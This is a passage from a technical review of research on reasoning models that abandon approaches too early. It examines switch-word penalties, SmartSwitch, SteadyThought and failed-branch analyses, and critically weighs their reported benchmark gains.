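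The only large change is Qwen3-8B's 9.3-point gain on programming. But every other method that kept the trace and edited the decoding or hidden states also raised that score, NOWAIT by 8.5 points and SEAL, which steers hidden states, by 11.6. This suggests that the baseline was unusually low, or that many kinds of intervention help this model with code. Excluding programming, the penalty slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy.

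The penalty hardly affected response length either, and the average token count on AIME 2024 changed by about 2% or less for each model. Across three other domains (multi-step stories, common-sense questions and medical questions), average accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the 1.5B model and rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty shortened responses but did not consistently improve accuracy. With the penalty, the 1.5B model used 20% fewer tokens on MATH500 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 21% fewer. The 1.5B model rose from 17.8% to 24.4% on the AIME problems of 2022 to 2024, but the 7B model fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems out of 30. Zhang, Wu and colleagues penalised "wait" as well as "alternatively", which may be why responses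 became shorter in their tests but not in those of Peng and colleagues.

In *CyclicReflex*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the penalty in 16 of 27 comparisons, the same in 7 and lower in 4, and most differences were a few points. They searched for good penalty settings but mention no separate set of questions for tuning, so the results may overstate its benefit.

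Their version of the rule also differs from the original. As they write the formula, the penalty covers at most the first 1,000 tokens of the trace and does not restart with each thought. It also applies to "wait" and "but". They capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which makes any method that shortens a trace more likely to help.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it made little difference whether switch words were made less likely or more likely. If frequent switching were the model's main problem, making them more likely should have clearly lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell from 86% to 85% on MATH500 and from 43% to 40% on AIME 2024, but rose from 31% to 33% on AIME 2025 and from 81% to 83% on AMC 2023, an easier contest. Penalising the words gave 87% on MATH500, 43% on AIME 2024, 30% on AIME 2025 and 85% on AMC 2023.

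### Justified switches and unlisted ones

Whether the penalty applies depends only on the word and on how many tokens ago the thought began. Suppose that, 100 tokens into a thought, the model's working shows that its equation has no solution. For the next 500 tokens, the rule subtracts the same amount from the logit of "alternatively" as it would if the approach were working. *SmartSwitch* makes this objection to TIP. In puzzles where a program tracks every branch, researchers can count how many of the penalised switches were justified.

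A light penalty could in principle suppress tentative switches but allow those made after an approach has failed, if the model assigns the latter a higher probability. For example, a penalty of $\alpha = 3$ would lower the probability of "alternatively" from 0.99 to only 0.83 after a failed approach, but from 0.30 to 0.02 for a tentative switch. A penalty of 20 blocks both kinds and did about as well in the tuning grid, so there is no sign that separating them contributed much to the gains.

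Fan and colleagues give an example of a correction that the penalty removed. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was working on a problem about seating people in a circle. Under ordinary decoding it wrote "Wait, no", reconsidered the effect of fixing one seat, and eventually reached the right answer. With the penalty it carried on from the same point with "Now, I need to find one person" and got the answer wrong.

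They also sorted this model's MATH500 responses into three groups by length and by the number of words such as "wait". The penalty raised accuracy in the group with the longest traces and the most such words, where the model was right only 21% of the time. It lowered accuracy in the other two groups, where the model was right 71% and 92% of the time. This fits the idea that hard problems produce more premature switches, but the token cap could also explain it, since the longest traces were the most likely to hit the cap before reaching an answer.

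In a separate test, the model retried 50 problems it had got wrong, after reading part or all of its own faulty trace. It recovered markedly less often with the penalty than with the paper's own method, which alternately raises and lowers the scores of the same words. A model in this position needs to abandon its current line of reasoning, and the penalty makes that harder.

The rule also misses any switch that doesn't begin with a listed word. Peng and colleagues give the example "Let me think about the coordinates". "Let" could also begin the next line of the same calculation, so adding it to the list would penalise ordinary work as well as switches.

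Lowering one word's probability raises the others'. When "alternatively" falls from 0.30 to 0.02, every word not on the penalty list becomes about 1.4 times as likely. If "Let" had a probability of 0.10 as the start of "Let me try another method", it rises to 0.14. Words that continue the current approach gain by the same factor, so when a switch word is blocked, the model will sometimes continue its approach and sometimes make the same switch in different words.

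### What fewer switch words show

R1's switch words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, which shows that the penalty suppressed the words it targeted. The count would have fallen even if R1 had changed approach just as often using different words. Wang and colleagues counted only the listed words and the gaps between them. Measuring persistence would require dividing the new traces into thoughts by their content, or checking whether the model finished its current approach when the penalty blocked a switch.

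The gaps lengthened, but by less than expected from the drop in switch words. If R1's traces had stayed the same length, with evenly spaced switch words, 59% fewer switch words would have made the average gap about 2.4 times as long, or 1,400 tokens, but it rose only to 942. On GPQA, QwQ produced about a third as many switch words as before, but the gaps grew by only 21%. The traces may have become shorter, or the remaining switch words may have been bunched together. The average also leaves out the text before the first switch word and after the last, because a gap needs a switch word at each end.

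Wang and colleagues also report that the weighted underthinking score fell in every comparison, for example from 40.6 to 35.8 for QwQ on AIME 2024. Correct answers count as 0, so higher accuracy alone lowers the score. Among wrong answers, the average fell from about 66 to 64 for QwQ and from 56 to 52 for R1. In QwQ's remaining wrong answers, most of the text still came after the first thought that the judges had accepted as correct.

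## Stopping only the switches that abandon a promising approach

TIP penalises justified and premature switches alike. A more selective method would intervene only when the abandoned approach was still viable, but viability is hard to judge while the model is writing and the correct answer is unknown. SmartSwitch (Zhang et al., October 2025) uses a second model to judge this. SteadyThought (Peng et al., October 2026) uses training problems with known answers to find which abandoned thoughts could have succeeded, then trains the model to continue them.

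### Grading a thought as the model leaves it

SmartSwitch scans the trace for phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Let me try another approach". The word "wait" alone does not trigger it. When it finds one of these phrases, it sends the preceding thought for scoring to Universal-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. SmartSwitch splits thoughts of more than 200 tokens at paragraph breaks and uses the score of the last piece. If the score is above 0.7, it rolls the trace back to just before the switch and inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea" and tells the model to keep exploring the same direction. It does this at most three times per problem.

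The grader isn't given the correct answer, so it can't work backwards from that answer as the judges in the original underthinking study could. But process reward models learn to grade whether steps are correct, and correct steps can belong to an approach that doesn't solve the problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, QwQ-32B had to count the values that 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take when parentheses are inserted. Its first thought mostly restated the problem and worked out the original value, 121. This thought scored 0.705 and triggered an intervention, although the model had barely begun an approach.

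### Short thoughts as a measure

To measure underthinking, Zhang and colleagues count the thoughts in a trace that are shorter than $L$ tokens:

$$UF_L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,|T_i| < L\,]$$

Here $M$ is the number of thoughts and $|T_i|$ is the length of thought $i$. With $L = 100$, the count rises with difficulty on MATH500 and is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

A thought's length is a weak proxy for whether the model abandoned it too early. A model may need only 50 tokens to find that an equation has no whole-number solution, and the justified switch that follows still adds to the count of short thoughts. So does a brief check of a finished answer. The abandoned ellipse approach in the original underthinking study was viable, but at 411 tokens it would be too long to count. Longer traces also get higher counts even if their mix of short and long thoughts is the same,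 and models write longer traces on hard problems.

SmartSwitch lowered the count on AIME 2024. But removing a switch joins two stretches of text into one longer thought, so the count would probably have fallen even if the reasoning had not improved.

### Large gains in whole problems

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on AIME, with these results for ordinary decoding and for SmartSwitch:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens per response, AIME 2024 |
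|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 → 40.0 | 20.0 → 36.7 | 14,974 → 13,487 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 → 66.7 | 30.0 → 53.3 | 14,663 → 14,240 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 → 76.7 | 43.3 → 53.3 | 14,129 → 14,480 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 → 76.7 | 46.7 → 66.7 | 15,375 → 13,188 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 → 86.7 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 16,924 → 15,940 |

The gains were far larger than TIP's, and four of the five models also wrote less. On MATH500, where the models had less room to improve, the gains were 0.6 to 2.0 points.

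All ten AIME scores with SmartSwitch correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. For example, 40.0% is 12 problems and 73.3% is 22. This is odd because, according to the paper, each score is an average over 32 responses per problem. With 30 problems that makes 960 responses, so a score could be any multiple of 1/960. Such an average would equal a whole number of problems about once in 32 times, and ten in a row would do so by chance about once in $10^{15}$.

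The scores therefore probably reflect one response per problem, or 32 nearly identical ones. The responses could be nearly identical because the paper mentions a fixed random seed for the 32 generations, and reusing one seed can reproduce the same text. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the four distilled models 16 times with the same seed. The 1.5B model's score stopped changing after one or two runs, but the 14B model's usually kept changing to the end.

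Scores from single runs on 30 problems vary widely. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs and recommended averaging at least ten runs. When Zhu and colleagues ran the unmodified 1.5B model 64 times on AIME 2024, its scores ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%. Seven of the runs reached at least 40.0%, the score reported for SmartSwitch.

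The baselines are also questionable. For the four distilled models, the baseline AIME 2024 scores equal DeepSeek's official figures, so Zhang and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the models. Their baseline AIME 2025 scores are low. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models 64 times and measured averages of 23.7%, 40.0%, 52.0% and 56.6%, from smallest to largest. Against those averages, the 7B model's gain shrinks from 23.3 points to 13.3, and the 14B model's from 10.0 to 1.3.

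Luck in single runs is still unlikely to explain the whole table. All eight SmartSwitch scores for the distilled models are above the averages Zhu and colleagues measured, by about 9 points overall. If the method had no effect, some of the scores should have been below those averages.

### A threshold that works at only one value

The results at different grading thresholds are harder to reconcile with a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues tried four thresholds on AIME 2024, and all five models scored higher at 0.70 than with ordinary decoding. At 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71, their average score was 4 to 5 points lower than with ordinary decoding. QwQ-32B scored 86.7% at 0.70 and 73.3% at each of the other thresholds, compared with 79.5% without SmartSwitch. Every model also scored exactly the same at 0.69 and 0.71.

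Closely bunched grades might explain part of this. The seven grades in the paper's examples lie between 0.705 and 0.723, and four of them are below 0.71, so raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 would cancel many interventions. Lowering it to 0.69 would keep those thoughts eligible, but weaker ones could use up the three interventions first. Even so, a method this sensitive would be hard to rely on for new problems. Zhang and colleagues don't mention tuning the 0.70 threshold on a separate set of problems, so the gains in the table are probably too high.

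Other tests help show whether the gain came from persistence or from the grader. Inserting the prompt at every switch, up to the limit of three, did not help the 1.5B model on AIME 2025. It scored 18.9%, compared with 20.0% under ordinary decoding. When three other process reward models chose the switches, it scored between 21.1% and 24.8%, and only Universal-PRM-7B brought the score to 36.7%. The scores of 18.9%, 21.1% and 24.8% do not correspond to whole numbers of problems, so the comparison may be between averages over several runs and a single run.

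If the gain is real, much of it comes from the grader, which has more than four times as many parameters as the 1.5B model and supplies outside information about which steps are sound. That explanation fits QwQ-32B less well, since the grader is much smaller than that model. A useful comparison would use the same grader without the prompt, for example to choose the best of several complete responses. SmartSwitch never checks whether a highly graded thought could have led to the answer, so its results give only indirect evidence about what models abandon.

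### Finding switches by entropy

SteadyThought does not depend on switch words alone. Peng and colleagues split each trace into steps at blank lines and examine every boundary between steps. A boundary counts as a switch if the next step opens with one of nine phrases, such as "another method", or if the model was very uncertain about its next token on both sides. They measure the uncertainty by entropy:

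$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v)$$

Entropy, calculated here with natural logarithms, is 0 when one token is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. If "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 0.83. The threshold is 1.3 for Qwen3-8B, which is the entropy of about 3.7 equally likely tokens, and 2.2 for the 1.5B model, which is the entropy of about nine.

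The idea is that many next tokens are plausible when a model is choosing a new direction, whereas in the middle of a calculation the next token is often nearly fixed. But a model can also be uncertain between two wordings of the same step, which can cause a false flag. To limit these errors, Peng and colleagues examined 60 traces per model and chose the lowest threshold at which at least 80% of the flagged boundaries were real changes of direction. People judged the clear cases and a language model judged the ambiguous ones. Up to a fifth of the flagged boundaries may therefore be false, and this procedure doesn't measure how many switches the detector misses.

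When both phrases and entropy were used to mark switches, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote 55% fewer tokens on MATH500. The reduction was 23% with phrases alone and 25% with entropy alone. It also fell to about 25–27% when the entropy threshold was changed to 1.0 or 1.6, so the 55% may partly reflect a favourable setting or training run. Accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 93.4% in all these versions.

### Forced continuation as a test of viability

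Peng and colleagues tested an abandoned thought by having the model finish it with switch words blocked. The blocked list also includes "check", "verify", "again", "now" and "maybe", so the model had to proceed with little self-correction. A correct answer is more direct evidence than a grader's score that the thought was viable, because the model has completed a solution from it.

The model's input includes none of the rest of the trace, so a continuation from the fifth thought may fail because it lacks a value found in the second, even if the approach was sound. The missing text can also make the task easier by removing several failed attempts from the input. A pass therefore shows that the thought is compatible with a correct solution when the model starts afresh, but not that staying with the approach in the original trace would have worked.

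Peng and colleagues applied the test to 1,051 traces per model, on problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. Each model's traces contained between 13,389 and 16,177 thoughts in total. Between 11.6% and 13.8% of the thoughts passed both the answer test and a filter that removed overly long examples.

They also estimated how many viable thoughts the test rejected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the reference solution, judged about 8% of a sample of rejected thoughts to be potentially viable. Counting those would raise the viable share to about a fifth. If that is roughly right, penalizing every switch mostly discourages the model from leaving thoughts it could not have finished, which may help explain TIP's small gains.

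However, the share is not a rate of premature switching, because Peng and colleagues describe no filter for thoughts that already contain the answer, which should pass the test easily. They also do not limit the test to traces that ended in a wrong answer.

One of the paper's examples looks more like overthinking than premature switching. Qwen3-8B had to find $p$, $q$ and $r$ such that $x^3 - 3x^2 + 4x - 1$ divides $x^9 + px^6 + qx^3 + r$. By its third thought it was checking $p = 6$, which is correct. It then spent eight more thoughts comparing methods and rechecking its work until it reached the limit of 14,336 tokens without giving an answer. After training, the model solved the problem in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens.

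### Training on the point of departure

Each thought that passes supplies a pair of continuations from the same starting text, the question $Q$ and the thought $T$. The preferred continuation $y_w$ is the forced one that reached the answer. The rejected continuation $y_l$ is everything the original trace contained after the thought. The training loss adapts SimPO, a method for learning from preferences that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024:

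$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid Q,T) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid Q,T) - \gamma\right)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Its parts work as follows:

- $\log \pi(y \mid Q,T)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to a continuation, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.
- Dividing by the length $|y|$ turns the sum into an average per token. Otherwise a long continuation would usually score lower simply because it has more tokens.
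- $\beta$ sets how strongly differences between the two averages count. Peng and colleagues used 2 for most models.
- $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred continuation should lead. It was 1 for the 1.5B model.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is close to 0 when the preferred continuation leads by much more than the margin, and large when it trails.

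Suppose the preferred continuation averages −0.4 per token and the rejected one −0.3. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bracket equals −1.2 and the loss is about 1.46. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −1.3, the bracket becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The thought $T$ appears only as context, so the loss is not computed on its tokens, whereas GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. But the rejected continuation may be thousands of tokens long, and the loss lowers the probability of all of it, including any good work after the switch.

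### Shorter traces and smaller gains in accuracy

Peng and colleagues trained four models on mathematics only. The averages below cover MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and the LiveCodeBench programming problems, and the last two columns show programming separately:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Programming accuracy (%) | Programming tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4 → 57.3 | −30.0% | 30.3 → 33.2 | −23.8% |
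| Qwen3-8B | 80.2 → 84.2 | −34.5% | 71.8 → 83.2 | −20.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7 → 82.0 | −19.3% | 70.1 → 74.8 | −21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9 → 87.8 | −20.4% | 82.6 → 85.9 | −15.9% |

The savings carried over to programming, although the training data included no programming. Qwen3-8B's programming score rose by 11.4 points, but several unrelated methods raised it by about as much, so the gain is weaker evidence for this method than it looks. Excluding programming, the model's average gain is 1.5 points.

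The effect also carried over to Chinese examination problems, where the 1.5B model wrote 38% fewer tokens and Qwen3-8B 58% fewer, and accuracy rose by 3.5 and 2.4 points respectively. The training problems and the blocked words were in English, so the models must have learned something more general than avoiding a list of words.

SteadyThought's improvement in accuracy may come largely or even entirely from more traces finishing within the token limit. On AIME 2024, the unmodified 14B model scored 60.4% under Peng and colleagues' limit of 14,336 tokens and 69.2% under Zhu and colleagues' limit of about 32,000. SteadyThought raised the score under the shorter limit to 64.6%. Similarly, training raised the 1.5B model's score from 27.5% to 30.8% under the shorter limit, while the unmodified model scored 31.2% under the longer one.

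The largest reduction in text, 63.8%, was for Qwen3-8B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its accuracy there was 95.6% before training and 95.7% after, so nearly all the removed text had been unnecessary for reaching the answer.

### Persistence or shorter training targets

The preferred continuations were usually much shorter than the rejected ones, so a model could learn from them to be brief without learning to persist. Peng and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning models on the preferred continuations alone. The 1.5B model's average response on MATH500 then fell from 4,385 tokens to 2,661, close to the 2,691 it averaged with the full method. But its accuracy also fell, from 82.0% to 78.0% on MATH500 and from 27.5% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, whereas the full method raised its MATH500 accuracy to 83.6%.

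For this model, then, imitating short examples was enough to shorten traces, and contrasting them with the rejected text protected accuracy. Qwen3-8B lost little or no accuracy from imitation, but its MATH500 traces became 36% shorter, compared with 55% under the full method.

Choosing which switches to stop also seems to matter. NOWAIT, which bans similar words throughout decoding, also shortened traces, but it lowered the accuracy of three of the four models on AIME 2024 by 5.4 to 11.2 points. SteadyThought blocked such words when generating continuations, used only the continuations that reached the right answer, and let the trained models write the words freely. The comparison is suggestive, although NOWAIT is a decoding rule and SteadyThought involves training.

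Neither comparison isolates the effect of persistence. A test could do so by keeping the same long rejected text and making the preferred continuation a short, correct one that *changes* approach. If training on those pairs helped as much, brevity and correctness would explain the gain. Peng and colleagues do not report such a test.

They did test whether the trained models could still leave a bad approach, using the traces with a wrong first thought. The 1.5B model's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.3% and Qwen3-8B's from 23.5% to 26.6%, and both models' continuations became about 30% shorter. The gains could come from wasting fewer tokens, which leaves more of the token limit for finding and finishing another approach. They cannot come from persisting with the first thought, because that thought was wrong.

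## How an abandoned branch affects the reasoning after it

Peng and colleagues found that models usually failed even after correctly abandoning a wrong first thought. The problems may have been hard, but the abandoned text also stays in the model's input, where it can affect every later token. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect by removing failed branches from wrong traces and having the models continue.

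### Turning a trace into a graph

To find the branches, they gave each trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, and asked for a diagram in the Graphviz language. Each distinct reasoning step became a node. An arrow ran from one step to another if the later step used information from the earlier one, so a new attempt branched off from the step it built on, not from the dead end before it. Claude coloured failed attempts pink and successful steps blue. The failed-step fraction is the share of pink nodes:

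$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

The invented trace about the sum of two cubes has five parts: a problem statement, two steps on the quadratic, one on the identity and a final answer. If Claude marked both quadratic steps as failed, the failed fraction would be 2/5, or 0.4, even though the quadratic was viable.

Feng and colleagues point out that "failed" describes what happened within the trace, such as the model abandoning a branch, not whether the steps were correct. A trace can reach a wrong answer even when every node is blue, meaning that none failed. They report that all the code for the graphs compiled, but this doesn't show that Claude coloured the nodes correctly.

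### Comparing traces of the same question

The study covered eight open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and OpenAI GPT-oss families, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Each model wrote 16 traces for every question in GPQA Diamond and for each of 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics contest problems.

To control for difficulty, Feng and colleagues compared traces only with others for the same question. If $m_{ij}$ is the failed-step fraction of trace $j$ on question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they calculated

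$$r = \text{corr}\left(m_{ij} - \bar m_i,\; y_{ij} - \bar y_i\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the traces for question $i$. They left out questions that a model always or never got right.

A lower fraction of failed steps was associated with correct answers in all ten models, on both test sets. Length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps predicted correctness less consistently. For Claude on mathematics, more reviewing was even associated with higher accuracy. The depth of the first failed step in the graph made little difference.

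As with the number of thoughts, though, a correct trace may have fewer failures just because the model stopped once an approach worked. In the earlier example, where the model tries up to ten approaches with a 10% chance each, the share of approaches that failed would average 64% in correct traces and 100% in wrong ones, even if no failure affected the next attempt.

Feng and colleagues also generated 64 answers to each question and chose the one with the lowest fraction. Compared with choosing at random, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 5 to 13 points, and it also raised every model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Claude drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers and was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics, so it probably wasn't just solving the problems itself.

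The test shows only that the fraction predicts correctness, because the traces were already complete when an answer was selected. They call this causal evidence because they changed the selection rule, but a selection rule can raise accuracy without identifying a cause of errors. In the original underthinking study, choosing the shortest answer also raised accuracy, and that did not show that length causes errors.

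### Too much branching and too little

A low fraction isn't always a good sign. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to turn traces into trees. The model summarised each trace as numbered steps, matched each thought to one or more steps, and labelled the thought as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. A thought that returned to an earlier step started a new branch there.

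They then trained a graph neural network to predict from a tree whether the answer was right. Averaged over five models, it was correct about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a predictor that used only length. Half the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. The parts of the trees that most influenced the predictions for wrong answers fell into four patterns:

- **Over-branching:** many explorations or checks start from one point.
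- **Step redundancy:** the model writes many thoughts about a single step.
- **Direct reasoning:** the trace runs to a much deeper step with almost no branching.
- **Skipped thinking:** the trace jumps several steps ahead without the work in between.

A trace that follows one wrong approach without abandoning it can have a failed-step fraction of zero. Training a model to minimise the fraction could therefore teach it never to try a second approach.

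However, Jiang and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, so their network may partly have learned to recognise hard ones. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested a score based only on problem difficulty on 192,000 R1 answers. Without using the trace, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 87% of the time. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanations, also links branching and backtracking in the middle of a trace to wrong answers across eight models, but it compares answers within each dataset, not within each question.

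### Removing the failed branch

For the editing experiment, Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, all on HARP problems. Claude marked where each failed branch began and ended. They cut each trace in three ways, at both its first and its last failed branch:

1. Keep everything through the end of the failed branch and delete the rest.
2. Delete the failed branch as well.
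3. Delete the failed branch but put a short summary of it in its place.

The models continued eight times from each version, with no token limit, for a total of 11,520 continuations. The figures give the percentage that reached the right answer:

| Model and place of the cut | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
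| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has backtracked. This claim is still in the abstract of the 2026 ICML version of *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* The standard deviations in the 2025 version are 0.7 to 1.7 points, small enough that they must reflect only the randomness of the continuations. A different set of 80 traces could shift the averages by more.

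### Wrong traces and second chances

Removing the branch means cutting the same wrong trace at an earlier point, and that would tend to raise accuracy whatever the deleted text contained. Let $V_1$ be the chance of a right answer from the start of some stretch of text, and $V_2$ the chance from its end. Over all the ways the model might write the stretch, $V_2$ averages out to $V_1$. But among the traces that go on to end wrong, the average is lower:

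$$E[V_2 \mid \text{wrong}] = V_1 - \frac{\text{Var}(V_2)}{1 - V_1}$$

For example, suppose the chance of a correct answer is $V_1 = 0.3$ before the stretch, and the stretch changes it to $V_2 = 0.5$ or $V_2 = 0.1$ with equal probability. Traces at 0.1 are more likely to end wrong, so they make up most of the wrong traces, and the average $V_2$ among wrong traces is about 0.24. Deleting the stretch from these traces would bring their average chance back to 0.3.

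In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 at ten evenly spaced points. In the traces they show, continuations often succeeded from early cuts and rarely from late ones. Part of that decline may come from their token limit, which left less room to continue after a late cut. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that a model rewriting the end of a trace is less likely to reach the same answer again if that answer was wrong.

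The 2025 version of the study reports no control that deletes other text of the same length instead of a failed branch, but its results allow a rough comparison. R1's accuracy fell from 29.4% to 20.9% over the first failed branch, was 23.8% just before the last one, and fell to 9.7% after it. Accuracy therefore fell over the failed branches but not over the text between them. GPT-oss-120B shows nearly the same pattern, with 28.1% after the first branch and 27.3% before the last. This suggests that failed branches lower accuracy more than other text in the same traces. However, the comparison assumes that the last failed branch began after the first one ended. Claude marked each branch as starting where it diverged from a successful step, which could be far back in the trace, so the two deleted stretches may sometimes overlap.

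Accuracy could also drop over a failed branch because an approach that might have worked has already failed. Suppose a model's first approach works 20% of the time, and when it fails, the next approach works 10% of the time. Before the first approach, the model's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. After the first approach has failed, it is 10%. Deleting the failed branch lets the model try the first approach again, so accuracy rises even if the failed text does not affect the second approach.

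The summaries help to tell these explanations apart because they remove the full failed text but still tell the model that the approach failed, which gives it less reason to retry. At the last failed branch, R1 scored 22.6% with the summary and 9.7% with the full text. This suggests that the text itself does harm, unless R1 ignored the summary and retried the approach anyway. For GPT-oss-120B at the first failed branch, removing the text gained 8.3 points, while replacing it with the summary gained only 1.4. Most of the gain from removal may have come from a second chance at the approach, or even a short mention of the failed approach may have been enough to mislead the model.

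The study also doesn't report accuracy for starting the same questions from scratch, so it's unclear whether the text left after removal helped or hurt. Bulut argues that experiments of this kind need such a baseline, with the same total number of tokens. In all nine matched comparisons with Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, continuing from the model's own text beat starting over. But the model usually succeeded from the points it continued from, so these comparisons provide little evidence about traces that are going wrong.

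### Failed attempts placed in the input

Experiments that insert a failed attempt and compare the results with a clean start provide stronger evidence that such text does harm. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it, then write a new one. On 132 GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 35.7% for GPT-oss-120B and from 57.6% to 34.2% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models, tested only on mathematics, lost much less accuracy. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the losses.

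Cheng and colleagues directly measured how a wrong draft influences later solutions in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, even when the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect.

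Recognising that a draft was wrong did not reliably help either. Even when GPT-oss-20B correctly judged a draft to be wrong, it was far less accurate than when it started without one, whereas some other models largely recovered. Training GPT-oss-20B to start afresh after rejecting a draft raised its accuracy on ten AIME 2024 problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 51.9% it scored without a draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

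These drafts were complete solutions in the prompt, often by another model, rather than branches the model had started and dropped itself. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, came closer by inserting unhelpful text into the traces of distilled R1 models. When asked, the models could usually tell that a thought about a different question was irrelevant, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same thought opened their own trace. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model had been given the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant thought. In 29, it re-evaluated its work at least once, but only within its current line of reasoning.

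That experiment tests whether a model leaves an approach, not what happens afterward, but it suggests that announcing a change may do little to bring one about. Jeon and colleagues tested this by inserting text into failed traces. Inserting "Wait", an instruction to solve the problem differently, or even "banana" gave about the same success rate as inserting nothing. Putting the text in a new user message worked substantially better. The earlier approach stays in the input after a model writes "alternatively", so it can still shape how the model pursues its new subgoal.

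### Whether the model should have stayed

None of this shows that the model was wrong to abandon a branch. Claude's pink label covers both viable approaches and dead ends, and Feng and colleagues never tested whether a failed branch could succeed if the model continued it. *ARBOR* (2026) similarly objects to methods that treat switches as harmful without checking the individual step. Peng and colleagues' estimates imply that at most about a fifth of thoughts were viable. If the same holds here, most of the deleted branches were dead ends and the model was justified in leaving them.

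Even a justified switch may then have a lasting cost, which changes the calculation of which approach to try first. With two independent approaches, the order affects the expected work but not the chance that one of them succeeds. Now suppose that failing at one approach lowers the other's chance of success by a fraction $\delta$. The chances of solving the problem become:

- A first: $p_A + (1 - p_A)(1 - \delta)\,p_B$
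- B first: $p_B + (1 - p_B)(1 - \delta)\,p_A$

The difference is $\delta(p_A - p_B)$, so if only accuracy matters, the model should start with the approach more likely to work. With $p_A = 0.5$, $p_B = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.5$, starting with A solves the problem 57.5% of the time and starting with B 47.5%. Trying the less likely approach first can therefore lower accuracy, even when it uses few tokens and the model leaves it at the right moment.

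## Tracking every branch and subgoal in puzzle traces

The experiments on mathematics relied on language models to estimate whether an abandoned approach was viable. For some puzzles, a program can check this exactly because the rules determine every possible continuation. Researchers can then count the subgoals a model drops, the branches it returns to, and the switches that were justified.

### Systematic search and wandering

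Puzzles also allow a precise definition of a thorough search. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes a problem as a set of states, a rule for moving between them, a starting state and one or more goals. The paper calls a search systematic if every move follows the rule, the search reaches a goal, and every state it visits helps either to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end, and wandering otherwise.

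They argue that wandering does little harm on shallow problems and a great deal on deep ones. Take a tree that splits in two at every level, with $m$ solutions at depth $d$. A solver that checks every branch will find one eventually. Now suppose that at each level the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$, and never comes back to a branch it missed. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

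$$p = 1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m$$

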